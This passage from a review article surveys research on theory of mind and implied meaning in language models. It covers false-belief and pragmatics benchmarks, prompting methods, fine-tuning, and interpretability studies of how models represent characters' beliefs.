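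Even with that weakness in the test, GPT-4 answered only 70% of 400 sampled ToMi questions correctly when Shapira and colleagues tested it, and 73% when it reasoned step by step. The sample included easier questions about where the boots were.

Street and colleagues (2024) reported much better results in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They asked five models and a group of adults to judge statements about short stories, some with up to six levels of nesting. GPT-4 matched the adults overall and beat them at the sixth level. Its advantage there may have more to do with memory than with understanding minds, because people struggle at this depth largely from having to keep the whole chain in mind, whereas a model can refer back to every word of the story.

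### Spelling out who knows what

If models often track events correctly but lose track of who saw them, reminders should help. Jeon and Lee (2026) tested this in two ways in *PICTURE*. They first added a note such as "Liam does not know that" to ToMi stories before each event that a character had missed. This substantially improved answers to false-belief questions without worsening answers to true-belief questions. But the notes give the model the information it is supposed to infer.

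The PICTURE prompt instructs the model to list what the character does and doesn't know, then think step by step. SimToM, an earlier method, has the model remove events the character doesn't know about before it answers. The table gives scores on false-belief questions from BigToM, a set of stories written by a language model.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 41.1% | 88.6% |
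| Think step by step | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| SimToM | 70.4% | 91.5% |
| PICTURE | 86.0% | 96.5% |

GPT-3.5 could evidently infer who knew what in most of these stories, but it usually didn't use that information unless prompted, much like the people who reached for the hidden tape. GPT-4o depended much less on such prompts. But a prompt that asks what a character doesn't know reveals that the character's ignorance matters to the answer. The user who asks an agent to delete her old drafts gives no such hint, because she doesn't know she is mistaken.

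### Studies from 2026

The 2026 studies cover newer models and go beyond the usual false-belief stories, but none includes the strongest commercial models available late that year. Their most recent commercial model is GPT-5, from August 2025.

Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, also used Strange Stories, comparing GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3 with 30 Hungarian university students who were fluent in English. In one story, soldiers capture an enemy and ask where his army's tanks are. He knows that they expect him to lie, so he tells them the truth. In one set of altered stories, the researchers removed repeated clues, explicit mentions of mental states, and words that signal cause and effect. In another set, they added distractions, such as the prisoner having a concussion.

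GPT-4o did about as well as the students. Removing clues didn't significantly lower its scores or theirs, but it lowered those of the three small models (Gemma, Llama and Phi) far more. Distractions significantly lowered all scores except GPT-4o's. With only about ten students for each version, though, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Because Babarczy and colleagues changed published stories mostly by cutting and adding phrases, a model that had seen the originals might still have recognised them. Van Duijn and colleagues had guarded against this in a 2023 study by writing new situations as well as changing names and places. The models they tested that had instruction training still did well, while those with only pretraining did slightly worse.

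Babarczy and colleagues also used stories that don't involve anyone's thoughts. Some were about physical causes, such as a burglar who steps on an animal and sets off an alarm. Others were about invented animals, so that knowledge of real ones wouldn't help. GPT-4o and the students did about as well on the mental stories as on the physical ones, and did worst on the invented animals. The older and smaller models did worse on the mental stories than on the physical ones. GPT-4o's results therefore show no sign of a special weakness in reasoning about minds, but they don't show a special ability either, because general skill at filling gaps in a story could explain them. Evidence from inside a model partly supports this kind of general explanation. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found that some of the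 components Qwen2.5-14B uses for false beliefs also respond to outdated photographs.

Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *MuSeToM*, asked when a character should change her belief. In one example, Noor believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk. If she tastes almonds in the foam, she should conclude that it is almond milk. But the people who labelled the answers judged that she shouldn't if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby. The test describes 2,415 such cues in words, involving sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste and the sense of one's own movement.

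| Model or group | Should the belief change? | What does the character now believe? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85% | 75% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 67% | 75% |
| Three graduate students | 94% | 94% |

The models often inferred that a character had changed their mind because of a noticeable but weak cue. This may reflect difficulty judging evidence rather than keeping track of who has it. How much the carton should influence Noor's belief is also debatable. A barista who has just put down the almond milk has probably used it, and a model that makes this inference isn't confused about Noor's mind. The annotators were three graduate students, who agreed with one another fairly well but not perfectly and are too few to show how most people would answer.

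Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play games instead of answering questions about characters, which makes it harder to succeed by recognising a familiar story. In one game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect, so a good player had to predict both its choices and how it would react to the player's own. Each game lasted 150 rounds.

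GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less, unless the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. With that prompt, GPT-4.1 also matched people's earnings. In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and did better than people.

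The prompt may have helped GPT-4.1 by making it think about its opponent, the employer, whose choices it predicted better than chance. But DeepSeek's average payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 although its predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's rose from 14.2 to 22.4 although its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped DeepSeek and Gemini mainly by making them less predictable.

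## Understanding implied meaning

Most false-belief tests ask what a character thinks. To test whether models can also work out what a speaker implies, as Ruth did with Ben's remark about the dentist, researchers usually ask multiple-choice questions about what the speaker meant.

### Early tests

Laura Ruis and colleagues used one of the simplest tests of implied meaning in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023). In one item, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies that he has to work. The exchange is followed by "which means", and the model is correct if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". People got 86.2% of such items right. Models with only pretraining did little better than guessing unless they saw worked examples first. Models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions did much better, and GPT-4 matched the average person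 when it saw worked examples and reasoned step by step. These models may have learned what people imply during pretraining, and instruction training may only have taught them to use that knowledge when answering a question.

In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2023) offered several wrong answers, each reflecting a different kind of mistake, because a wrong "yes" to a yes-or-no question doesn't show why the model went wrong. In one item, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The right answer is that he doesn't want to listen to them. One wrong answer is a literal reading of his remark, and another is that he is enjoying the air conditioning. The test covered seven phenomena: irony, white lies, indirect requests, metaphor, jokes, replies that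 break one of Grice's maxims, and whether two sentences make a coherent story.

Hu and colleagues compared seven models with 374 people. The three models with fewer than a billion parameters did no better than chance. The best ones, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came close to people on some phenomena but struggled with jokes, irony and broken conversational maxims, all of which involve speakers doing something unexpected. When people got an item wrong, they mostly chose the literal answer. Text-davinci-002 did too, but chose it more often than people did.

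Two further experiments suggest how the models did this. When Hu and colleagues removed the stories and left only the remarks, both people and models lost the most accuracy on irony, so the models weren't just recognising sentences that sound ironic. But when the researchers shuffled the words of the stories, the best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. Shuffling destroys most of the information about who did what, so these models may have relied on individual words, such as "fighting" appearing near "pleasant". The researchers didn't test people on the shuffled stories.

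### From written examples to dialogue

*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tests whether newer models also cope with longer conversations and a second language. Its benchmark has 1,886 items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. In each language, 165 come from the written items Hu and colleagues used, and 718 are short exchanges from the collection Ruis and colleagues used. Cao and colleagues adapted these into Chinese, changing names and idioms where a literal translation would have sounded odd.

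The other 60 items in each language are longer dialogues from a sitcom, *The Big Bang Theory* for English and *My Own Swordsman* for Chinese. In one, someone asks a man with a stiff neck about massage, and he replies that he relishes "the thought of a stranger covering my body with oil". The model has to recognise that he finds the idea unappealing.

The eight models were Gemini-3.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three sizes of Qwen3 and three Llama models. Gemini did best, scoring 97% on the written English items and 86% on the English items taken from dialogue, including the short exchanges. In Chinese it scored 95% and 90%. DeepSeek came second in English with 88% and 69%, and the eight models averaged 74% and 55%. The 97% may overstate Gemini's ability, because the written items had been public for years and may have been in its training data.

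Jokes, irony and broken maxims appear in both the written items and the sitcom dialogues. Averaged over these three categories, every model did worse on the dialogues in both languages. This may be because a reader of a long dialogue sometimes has to combine clues from several turns, but the dialogues could also be harder for everyone. Cao and colleagues therefore gave the dialogues to ten native speakers of each language.

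| Sitcom dialogues | People | Gemini-3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Average of the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English jokes | 66% | 78% | 62% | 42% |
| English irony | 85% | 95% | 85% | 54% |
| English broken maxims | 79% | 87% | 65% | 53% |
| Chinese jokes | 66.5% | 85% | 78% | 42% |
| Chinese irony | 90% | 95% | 78% | 52% |
| Chinese broken maxims | 91% | 90% | 88% | 49% |

Gemini beat people in five of the six comparisons and was one point behind in the other, which is less than one question out of 20. Its biggest leads were on jokes, where the comparison is least informative. The "right" punchline is the one in the script, and someone who prefers a different ending hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything. Gemini may also have read the script online, although Cao and colleagues changed the names and condensed the scenes. Ten students per language are too few to establish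 small differences. Still, the table contains no evidence that the best model is worse than people at choosing the intended meaning, whereas most of the other models clearly are.

Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the built-in reasoning of Gemini, DeepSeek and the Qwen models so that it wouldn't interfere with their tests of different prompts. The scores might therefore underestimate what these models can do in normal use. They might also overestimate it, since Kou and colleagues found that reasoning often made models interpret "some" and "or" more literally.

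The models also made more literal errors than people did. Among wrong answers about irony in the Chinese dialogues, 76% of the models' answers took the speaker literally, compared with 15% of people's. In English the figures were 54% and 45%, but the gap was wider across all answers about irony because the models made more mistakes overall. The models took the speaker literally in about 25% of those answers, and people in about 6.5%. Literal answers often share words with the speaker's remark, which may make models more likely to choose them. The models' figures combine all eight models, so they mostly describe the weaker ones, which made most of the mistakes.

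The models from Chinese companies averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese, while the average for Gemini and the three Llama models fell from 66% to 56%. Gemini lost less than a point, so nearly all of the drop came from the Llama models. Differences in their training data might explain it, rather than a general advantage for models developed in the language of the test.

### What prompts change

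Cao and colleagues also asked the models to think step by step, or to consider what the speaker thinks, feels or intends, before answering. On average, step-by-step prompts helped most with the short exchanges, where accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points. Mental-state prompts helped most with the sitcom dialogues, raising accuracy by 4.6 points. Neither type of prompt worked for every model. Mental-state prompts raised Llama-3.3-70B's overall score from 67% to 71% in English and from 54% to 61% in Chinese, but lowered Gemini's by one to two points in both languages.

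On the written English items, literal answers made up 79% of errors with no special prompt, 80% with step-by-step prompts and 73% with mental-state prompts. However, many of the answers that were no longer literal were still wrong. The most effective mental-state prompt asked what the speaker meant "beyond the literal meaning". This is a strong hint, because the literal option was wrong in every item that had one, so a model could improve its score just by avoiding it.

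Explaining a linguistic theory in the prompt has similarly uneven effects. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that explaining Grice's theory to three small models raised their accuracy on irony by 15 to 23 points but lowered their accuracy on deceit by 2 to 11 points.

### The same words with different beliefs

A model can do well on most of these items without inferring what the speaker believes. The father in the car can hear his children fighting, so a model can detect the irony by comparing his words with the facts. The false-belief task was invented to solve the same problem, and its solution works here too. Test designers can keep the words and the facts the same and change only what the speaker knows.

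Suppose Carla and Dev have planned a picnic for noon, but by eleven it is pouring. Carla says to Dev, "Perfect weather for a picnic."

- In one version, they are standing together at the kitchen window. Carla can see the rain and knows that Dev can see it too, so she can't expect him to believe her. She is being ironic, and Dev might suggest a café.
- In the other version, Carla is phoning from a basement where she has been working since eight, when the sun was out. She thinks it is still sunny, so she means what she says. Dev should tell her that it is raining.

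A model that treats all praise of something bad as ironic will answer the kitchen version correctly but fail on the basement version. It would get half of such items right, but never both versions of the same item. Avoiding literal answers wouldn't help, because the literal answer is correct in the basement version. To get both versions right for the right reason, the model has to take account of what Carla has seen.

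The same method works for indirect requests. "Can you open the window?" is normally a request, but it is more likely to be a real question if the speaker believes that the window is stuck. The meaning should stay the same even if someone has secretly repaired the window, because it depends on what the speaker believes. In *Large Language Models and Theory of Mind* (2024), Agnese Lombardi and Alessandro Lenci proposed building items about indirect requests from false-belief tasks.

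In *What Do You Mean?* (2025), Lombardi and Lenci varied the beliefs in stories that used indirect requests or irony. The models sometimes recovered what the speaker intended, but the researchers concluded that the models hadn't done so by reasoning about beliefs. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), the same researchers put GPT-4 in simulated social situations and found that it often failed to choose actions that fitted what people believed. Such failures are weaker evidence about understanding, since a model can interpret a remark correctly and still choose an unsuitable action.

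These conclusions don't hold for every model, since gpt-oss-120b interpreted "some" according to what the speaker had checked, and GPT-4 handled the rewritten faux pas stories. Some models can evidently use a speaker's knowledge when the story makes it prominent, but a model that does this when interpreting "some" may not do it when interpreting irony.

Some implicatures may not require theory of mind. In a January 2026 talk, *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models. Pragmatics or Theory of Mind?*, Lombardi and Lenci presented 708 items meant to separate these implicatures from those that do require it. Someone who hears "John and Jerry bought a piano" can assume that they bought it together, because that is how people normally use such sentences. But if someone asks what happened to the roast beef and is told that the dog looks very happy, they have to work out why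 the speaker mentioned the dog. Comparing a model's scores on the two kinds could reveal a weakness that an overall average hides.

### What a speaker takes for granted

When Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", he seems to take for granted that Julian does. If he asks whether John *thinks* so, Paul's own belief is less clear. Linguists call the inference from the first question a projection inference, because the assumption remains even though the sentence is a question. Such inferences are a useful test of theory of mind because they are about what the speaker believes.

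Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to rate from 0 to 1 how certain a person named Paul was of a claim. They combined 20 verbs, such as "know" and "think", with 20 claims, and supplied a fact that made each claim more or less likely. For a claim about Julian, for example, the fact was either that he is Cuban or that he is German. In an earlier experiment, people had rated Paul as more certain when the fact made the claim likely, and their ratings also depended on the verb.

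All three models gave higher ratings when the claim was likely, though the effect was small for GPT-4. GPT-4 distinguished between the verbs much as people do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so when the claim was likely, but gave most verbs similarly low ratings when it was unlikely. When Pan and Bergen asked whether Paul *believes* the claim instead of whether he is certain of it, GPT-4 responded to the background facts more like people do but no longer captured the differences between verbs.

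Pan and Bergen compared these ratings with the predictions of a Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model, which explicitly represents the speaker's belief. For "know" and "think", the RSA model's predictions fitted people's ratings better than any of the three language models' ratings did. Adding the RSA predictions to the language models' ratings significantly improved the fit, but adding the language models' ratings to the RSA predictions didn't. Pan and Bergen suggest that explicit representations of belief might be necessary for this kind of inference.

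The comparison doesn't establish that, because researchers had fitted three parameters of the Rational Speech Acts model to people's ratings but made no such adjustment to the language models. GPT-4 also matched people's ratings for "know" better than the Rational Speech Acts model did. And the experiment varied the background fact, but not whether Paul knew it. If Paul doesn't know where Julian comes from, that fact shouldn't affect what Paul takes for granted. A model could still do well by using every fact it read, whether or not Paul knew it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models were tracking his beliefs or just judging how likely the claim was.

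### Recognising and producing

A question can also take something false for granted, as in "How old is the current king of France?" A helpful answer points out that there isn't one. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Judith Sieker and Sina Zarrieß compared how well models answer such questions with how well they judge answers to them. They used two collections of German questions on political topics, False Scenarios and False Claims. As judges, the models had to classify each answer as accepting the false assumption, rejecting it or unclear.

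In another task, models either filled a gap with one of two words, such as "the" or "a", or judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Saying "a sun" instead of "the sun" suggests that there are several, so "a" is misleading when there is only one.

| Task | Model | Correct when producing | Correct when judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Scenarios | Mistral-7B | 2% | 33% |
| False Scenarios | GPT-4o | 84% | 78% |
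| False Claims | GPT-4o | 38% | 63% |
| Choosing a word | GPT-4o | 67% | 92% |
| Choosing a word | GPT-5 | 100% | 86% |
| Choosing a word | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 82% |

Most of the models were better at judging than at answering, but the difference between the two abilities is less clear than it appears in the table. Mistral scored 33% as a judge, which is what it would get by guessing among three labels. The prompt also gave the judges the false assumption, whereas a model answering the question had to notice it for itself. GPT-4o's results on False Claims could therefore mean that it recognises a correction when it sees one but often fails to notice that one is needed.

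The word-choice task is a fairer comparison, since both versions offer two options without pointing out the problem. Many models tended to write "a" even where they judged it inappropriate, perhaps because they were copying the article from earlier in the story. By contrast, the two strongest models always chose the right word but sometimes misjudged other sentences. A model's accuracy as a judge is thus a poor guide to what it will write, which matters because developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers.

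### Added context and training

Multiple-choice tests also make interpretation easier by listing the possible meanings. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task with 400 household scenes described in text. In each scene, a person does several things and then makes a request such as "hand me the dusty one", and the model has to identify the right object. The paper compares FISER, which has the model infer the person's goal before planning what to do, with CEMIR, which uses additional models to write a description and generate an image of each step.

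The two methods did not differ significantly in any of 16 comparisons across four models and four levels of difficulty. CEMIR's descriptions and images come from text the model already has, so they add no real information about what the person wants. How much the person left unsaid made far more difference than the choice of method, as GPT-5's results show.

| What the model has to work out | GPT-5 with FISER | GPT-5 with CEMIR |
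|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the literal request | 81% | 83% |
| The person's goal, from earlier actions | 18% | 18% |
| The goal and what the wording implies | 8% | 7% |
| A request that remains ambiguous | 7% | 8% |

In the last row, the text doesn't fully determine the answer without knowledge of the person's preferences, so that result isn't evidence of poor understanding. The drop from over 80% to 18% is more worrying, since the earlier actions are supposed to reveal the goal. GPT-5 had only one attempt at each scene in each run and had to choose from many objects, so these scores aren't comparable with Gemini's, where the choice was between four or five written options. Still, choosing the right interpretation from a list is only part of what an assistant has to do.

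Training can improve a model's interpretations directly. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, developed a method that needs neither human-written answers nor a stronger model to learn from:

1. The model writes thousands of situations in which someone implies something, with a question and an answer for each. It then rates them and discards the worse half.
2. It answers the remaining questions with instructions to compare what the speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else. This is the comparison at the heart of the Rational Speech Acts model.
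3. The researchers train the model on the reasoning that led to answers it judged correct, but without the instructions, so that it learns to make the comparison unprompted.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that the original model judges correct.

Park and colleagues measured accuracy on the items from Hu and colleagues, the yes-or-no implicatures, and a test of expressions that refer to one thing by naming another. The average gain was 5.4 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 5.5 for Qwen3-14B, 5.3 for Gemma-4-E4B and 6.7 for gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-14B ended up within a point of the human estimate on all three tests, including a score of 86.5% on the yes-or-no implicatures. Across three training runs, its average gain was slightly smaller, at 4.9 points. None of its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by much, and one rose.

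Park and colleagues tested whether the comparison with other possible remarks mattered by repeating the procedure with a general instruction to reason about what the speaker meant. Qwen3-14B then gained 3.0 points instead of 5.5. So a little over half of the improvement came from practice on questions the model had written itself, and the rest apparently came from considering what the speaker could have said instead. The difference is small, so the comparison would be worth repeating over several runs.

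The method depends on the model's own judgment of what is correct, which is less reliable than a program checking a sum. In 100 cases that Park and colleagues reviewed, the model's judgment agreed with human reviewers 80% of the time. Training still roughly halved two common kinds of error on the items from Hu and colleagues. Overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15, and failures to recognise what the speaker was trying to do fell from 40 to 22. But the models were no less likely to read too much into a remark, an error that could matter just as much when an agent acts on what it thinks its user meant.

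## How language models compute beliefs

A model that correctly interprets Carla's remark about the picnic in both versions may be tracking what she has seen, or it may be using a shortcut that the test's designers didn't anticipate. Researchers often can't tell which from test scores alone, but if they have the model's parameters, they can also examine the calculations that lead from the story to the answer.

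### Reading activations and changing them

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then predicts the next word from the activations at the last token.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict whether a character believes that a pitcher contains oat milk, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

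A causal intervention changes a model's activations to see whether its answer changes. Researchers often run a model on two prompts and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes as predicted, those activations affect it. Interventions can mislead too. Disabling part of a model may do general damage unrelated to beliefs, so researchers need to disable other parts for comparison. A computer search for activations that control the answer may also find some that the model doesn't normally rely on.

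A probe can distinguish belief from fact at one position in a text even when the model's choice between them depends on activations at another. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In one model, a probe at the colour word could tell perfectly whether the colour was Anna's belief or the fact. But the part of the activations there that controlled the answer worked almost equally well for questions about her belief and questions about the fact, because it stored the colour whether or not it was real. The choice between belief and fact depended on activations at the end of the question. When Steele and colleagues removed the part of these that selected Anna's belief from an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy on questions about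 her belief fell from 96% to zero.

### Signals of a character's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of characters' beliefs in Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" follows the story.

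The researchers trained two probes on each attention head, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other to predict whether Noor believed it. The truth probes worked on many heads. Most of the belief probes failed, but some in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

The probes couldn't have computed Noor's belief themselves. She believes the true statement if she saw the swap and the false one if she didn't. A probe of this kind only adds up weighted evidence, and no fixed weights for "she saw the swap" and "the statement is true" give the right answer in all four cases. So the model must already have combined the two facts, though it might not have used the result.

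Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activations in various directions while it answered questions. Without any push, the model got 33% of false-belief questions and 95% of true-belief questions right. Pushing along the direction that the probes had used to read the character's belief made almost no difference. Pushing towards the pattern for false statements that the character believes raised the false-belief score to 66% and lowered the true-belief score to 85%. The share of stories it got right in both versions rose from 31% to 58%, so the model must have had information about who was mistaken that it hadn't been using well. A greater readiness to assume that characters are mistaken could explain part of the change in scores, but not this rise.

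Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. In all of them, probes could generally detect from the first layers whether a statement was true, but only from the middle layers whether the character believed it. The probes worked even on models with only pretraining, but did better on larger models and on those with further training.

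When Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels, probes did no better than chance, so the original probes hadn't simply memorised their examples. They may still have relied on some regularity in the stories. Changes to the prompt that didn't alter its meaning could also make the probes less accurate. Editing the activations corrected some wrong answers, as it had in Mistral.

### Looking up who believes what

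Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to trace the whole calculation, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In one kind of story, Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. They propose that the model answers in five steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
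2. At each drink, it stores the marks of the matching character and container. "Coffee" gets those for the second character and the second container.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the last token.
4. Attention heads use these to find the drink with the same marks, and retrieve that drink's own mark, "second drink".
5. In later layers, attention heads use "second drink" to fetch the word "coffee".

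Researchers tested this with a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the first. If those activations already contain the word "tea", the model should give that answer. If they contain only "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories.

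Copying the activations from any layer between 34 and 52 did produce "beer", and copying them from layers after 56 produced "tea". This is strong evidence for the last two steps. If the swap had merely disrupted the model's processing, there would be no reason to expect "beer" from one range of layers and "tea" from another.

When a story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model needs a further step. Copying the activations for that sentence could change the model's answer about Bob's belief from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what information the model retrieves in this step. They ran their experiments on Qwen2.5-14B and on Llama-3.1-405B, which is unusually large for this kind of research.

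They used only stories that the models answered correctly, so the account explains the models' successes better than their failures. No character in their main set of stories has a false belief, because each container is filled only once and a character either knows what is in it or doesn't. The five steps would work just as well for answering what Carla put in the cup, a question that isn't about her beliefs.

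### Units selected by stories about minds

If understanding what people mean depends on theory of mind in language models, damaging the parts that handle beliefs should also make the models worse at pragmatics. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Emergent Social World Models*. Before the test, they compared the scores of 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatic ones. The models' average scores on the two groups of datasets had a correlation of 0.68.

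Larger models tend to do better on all tests, so theory-of-mind and pragmatic scores were likely to correlate anyway. After allowing for size and type of training, theory-of-mind scores still predicted pragmatic scores better than general language scores did. But skill at following a story could also explain this result, which makes it weaker evidence of a link between theory of mind and pragmatics. Many of the theory-of-mind and pragmatic tests used questions about short stories, while the general language tests required models to pick the grammatical sentence in a pair or judge whether one sentence followed from another.

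The second part of the study is more informative. It borrows a method that neuroscientists use to locate the theory-of-mind network in people's brains. The researchers had GPT-5 write stories modelled on those from brain-imaging experiments, in four sets:

- Stories about false beliefs and desires, with controls about outdated photographs, mechanical causes, and descriptions of people and things.
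- Ironic and deceptive remarks, with literal and meaningless remarks as controls.
- Games about dividing money, with questions about a player's reasons or, as a control, about who ends up with what.
- Decisions to harm someone knowingly, with accidents as controls.

In 20 of the models, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters, the researchers found the units (single activations within a layer) that differed most between the stories about minds and the control stories. They set these units, never more than 1% of a model's total, to zero and repeated the tests. For comparison, they also set to zero an equal number of units that hardly distinguished the two kinds of story.

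Averaged over all the models and ways of selecting units, disabling the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25 and pragmatic scores by 0.30 on a log-odds scale. These drops were 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from disabling the control units. Both differences are statistically credible, but small. A theory-of-mind score of 70% would fall to about 64.5% with the selected units disabled and to about 66% with the control units disabled. Roughly three-quarters of the drop therefore came from disabling units at all, rather than from which units were disabled.

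The average hides large differences between the sets of stories. The table shows how much more scores fell when the selected units were disabled than when the control units were. A negative number means disabling the control units lowered scores more.

| Stories used to select the units | Extra fall in theory of mind | Extra fall in pragmatics |
|---|---|---|
| Players' reasons in games | 0.49 | 0.50 |
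| False beliefs and desires | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Irony and deception | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Knowing harm | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| All four sets together | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Only the effects in the first two rows differ credibly from zero. For units selected by players' reasons, a theory-of-mind score of 70% would fall to about 56%, compared with 68% for the control units.

The units selected by the irony and deception stories had no extra effect on pragmatics, even though these stories are the closest to the pragmatic tests. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling. The model had to label each remark as literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless, and the right label was always "ironic" or "deceitful" for the stories about minds and never for the controls. The method may therefore have picked out units that help produce those words. Many of the selected units were in the last layers, which fits this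 explanation.

Two other results make it harder to conclude that the selected units are specific to reasoning about minds. Disabling them didn't credibly lower scores on the general language tests, but the effect on those tests wasn't credibly different from the effect on pragmatics. In 13 models that also took a test of tracking which box contains what, disabling the units selected by most sets of stories harmed this ability more than any other tested, including for the two sets that mattered most for theory of mind. Analogy solving generally suffered less. As with the ExploreToM stories, trouble tracking objects could explain part of the fall in theory-of-mind scores.

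### The same heads for beliefs, photographs and code

Sahin and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by asking whether a model uses the same parts for false beliefs as for outdated representations that don't belong to anyone's mind. Their main model was Qwen2.5-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads. They compared pairs of prompts such as these:

- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane.
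- Alice sees the food truck on Juniper Lane and watches Bob move it to Elm Avenue. Then she drives away.

The answer to "Where would Alice go to find the truck?" is Elm Avenue in both stories, but her belief is out of date in the first and up to date in the second. The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at the end of the second prompt with the same head's output at the end of the first.

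If the head carries the words "Elm Avenue", the swap should change nothing. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the swap should move the model towards answering "Juniper Lane", which is the truck's original location in the second story and the wrong answer to both prompts. Sahin and colleagues scored each head by how far the swap moved the model in this direction. The heads with the largest effects were mainly in layers 29 to 35 of 48.

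They used other pairs to find heads that affect which location the model names when Alice's belief is out of date in both stories, or up to date in both. These heads were mainly in layers 36 to 46, and few were also in the earlier group. When both the state of her belief and the answer changed, a head's effect closely matched the sum of its effects in the two simpler cases (correlation 0.98). So the model seems to detect that a belief is out of date in one stage and retrieve the answer in another.

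The researchers then replaced the belief with a photograph taken before or after Bob moves the truck, and asked where the photograph shows the truck. They also used a few lines of Python. If `a` is a list, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy that stays the same when an item in `a` changes, just as the old photograph and Alice's outdated belief stay the same when Bob moves the truck. But `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so the change shows up in `b` too.

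Mostly the same heads detected the mismatch in all three tasks. The heads' effects correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. Most heads have little effect on any of these tasks, so a few heads with strong effects largely determine these correlations.

A more demanding test was to change the outputs of 22 of the heads that respond to outdated beliefs, using the difference between outdated and current cases in each task. On the belief stories, the difference from photographs had 111% of the effect of the difference from beliefs, and the difference from code had 75%. But on code, the differences from beliefs and photographs had only 36% and 39% of the effect of the difference from code. The tasks evidently share a signal, but each also has a part that is specific to it.

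In the stories, the old location always comes first, so the heads' outputs might have encoded "choose the first place mentioned". Sahin and colleagues checked this with the Python task, where they could vary an item's position separately from whether the list was a copy. The detecting heads' outputs depended much more on whether the list was a copy or a second name than on position. Swapping still worked when the answer was in the same position in both programs.

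How the first stage influences the second is less certain. When the researchers altered the signal just before the later heads, those heads attended more to the other location, but the answers didn't always change to match. Adding a strong "outdated" signal to stories with true beliefs lowered accuracy from 93% to 64%, while removing the signal from stories with false beliefs lowered it only from 97% to 94%. The later heads' attention must be only one influence on the answer.

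This account fits well with Prakash and colleagues' account. The earlier heads could determine whether to look up the old location or the new one, and a lookback could then find it. Gemma-2-27B also showed the two stages for beliefs, and it used some of the same detecting heads for beliefs and photographs.

Other models also use shared machinery for different kinds of unreal situation. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied three models with about 3 billion parameters. They found activations that select the right colour for a hypothetical cup and used them to control answers about beliefs, the past and fiction. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random activations and 1 is full control, transfer between kinds averaged between 0.71 and 0.89. Activations found with paintings transferred less well. Beliefs did not stand out from the other kinds. However,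 the text always stated the character's belief, so the models did not have to infer it from what the character had seen.

### Whether the two studies conflict

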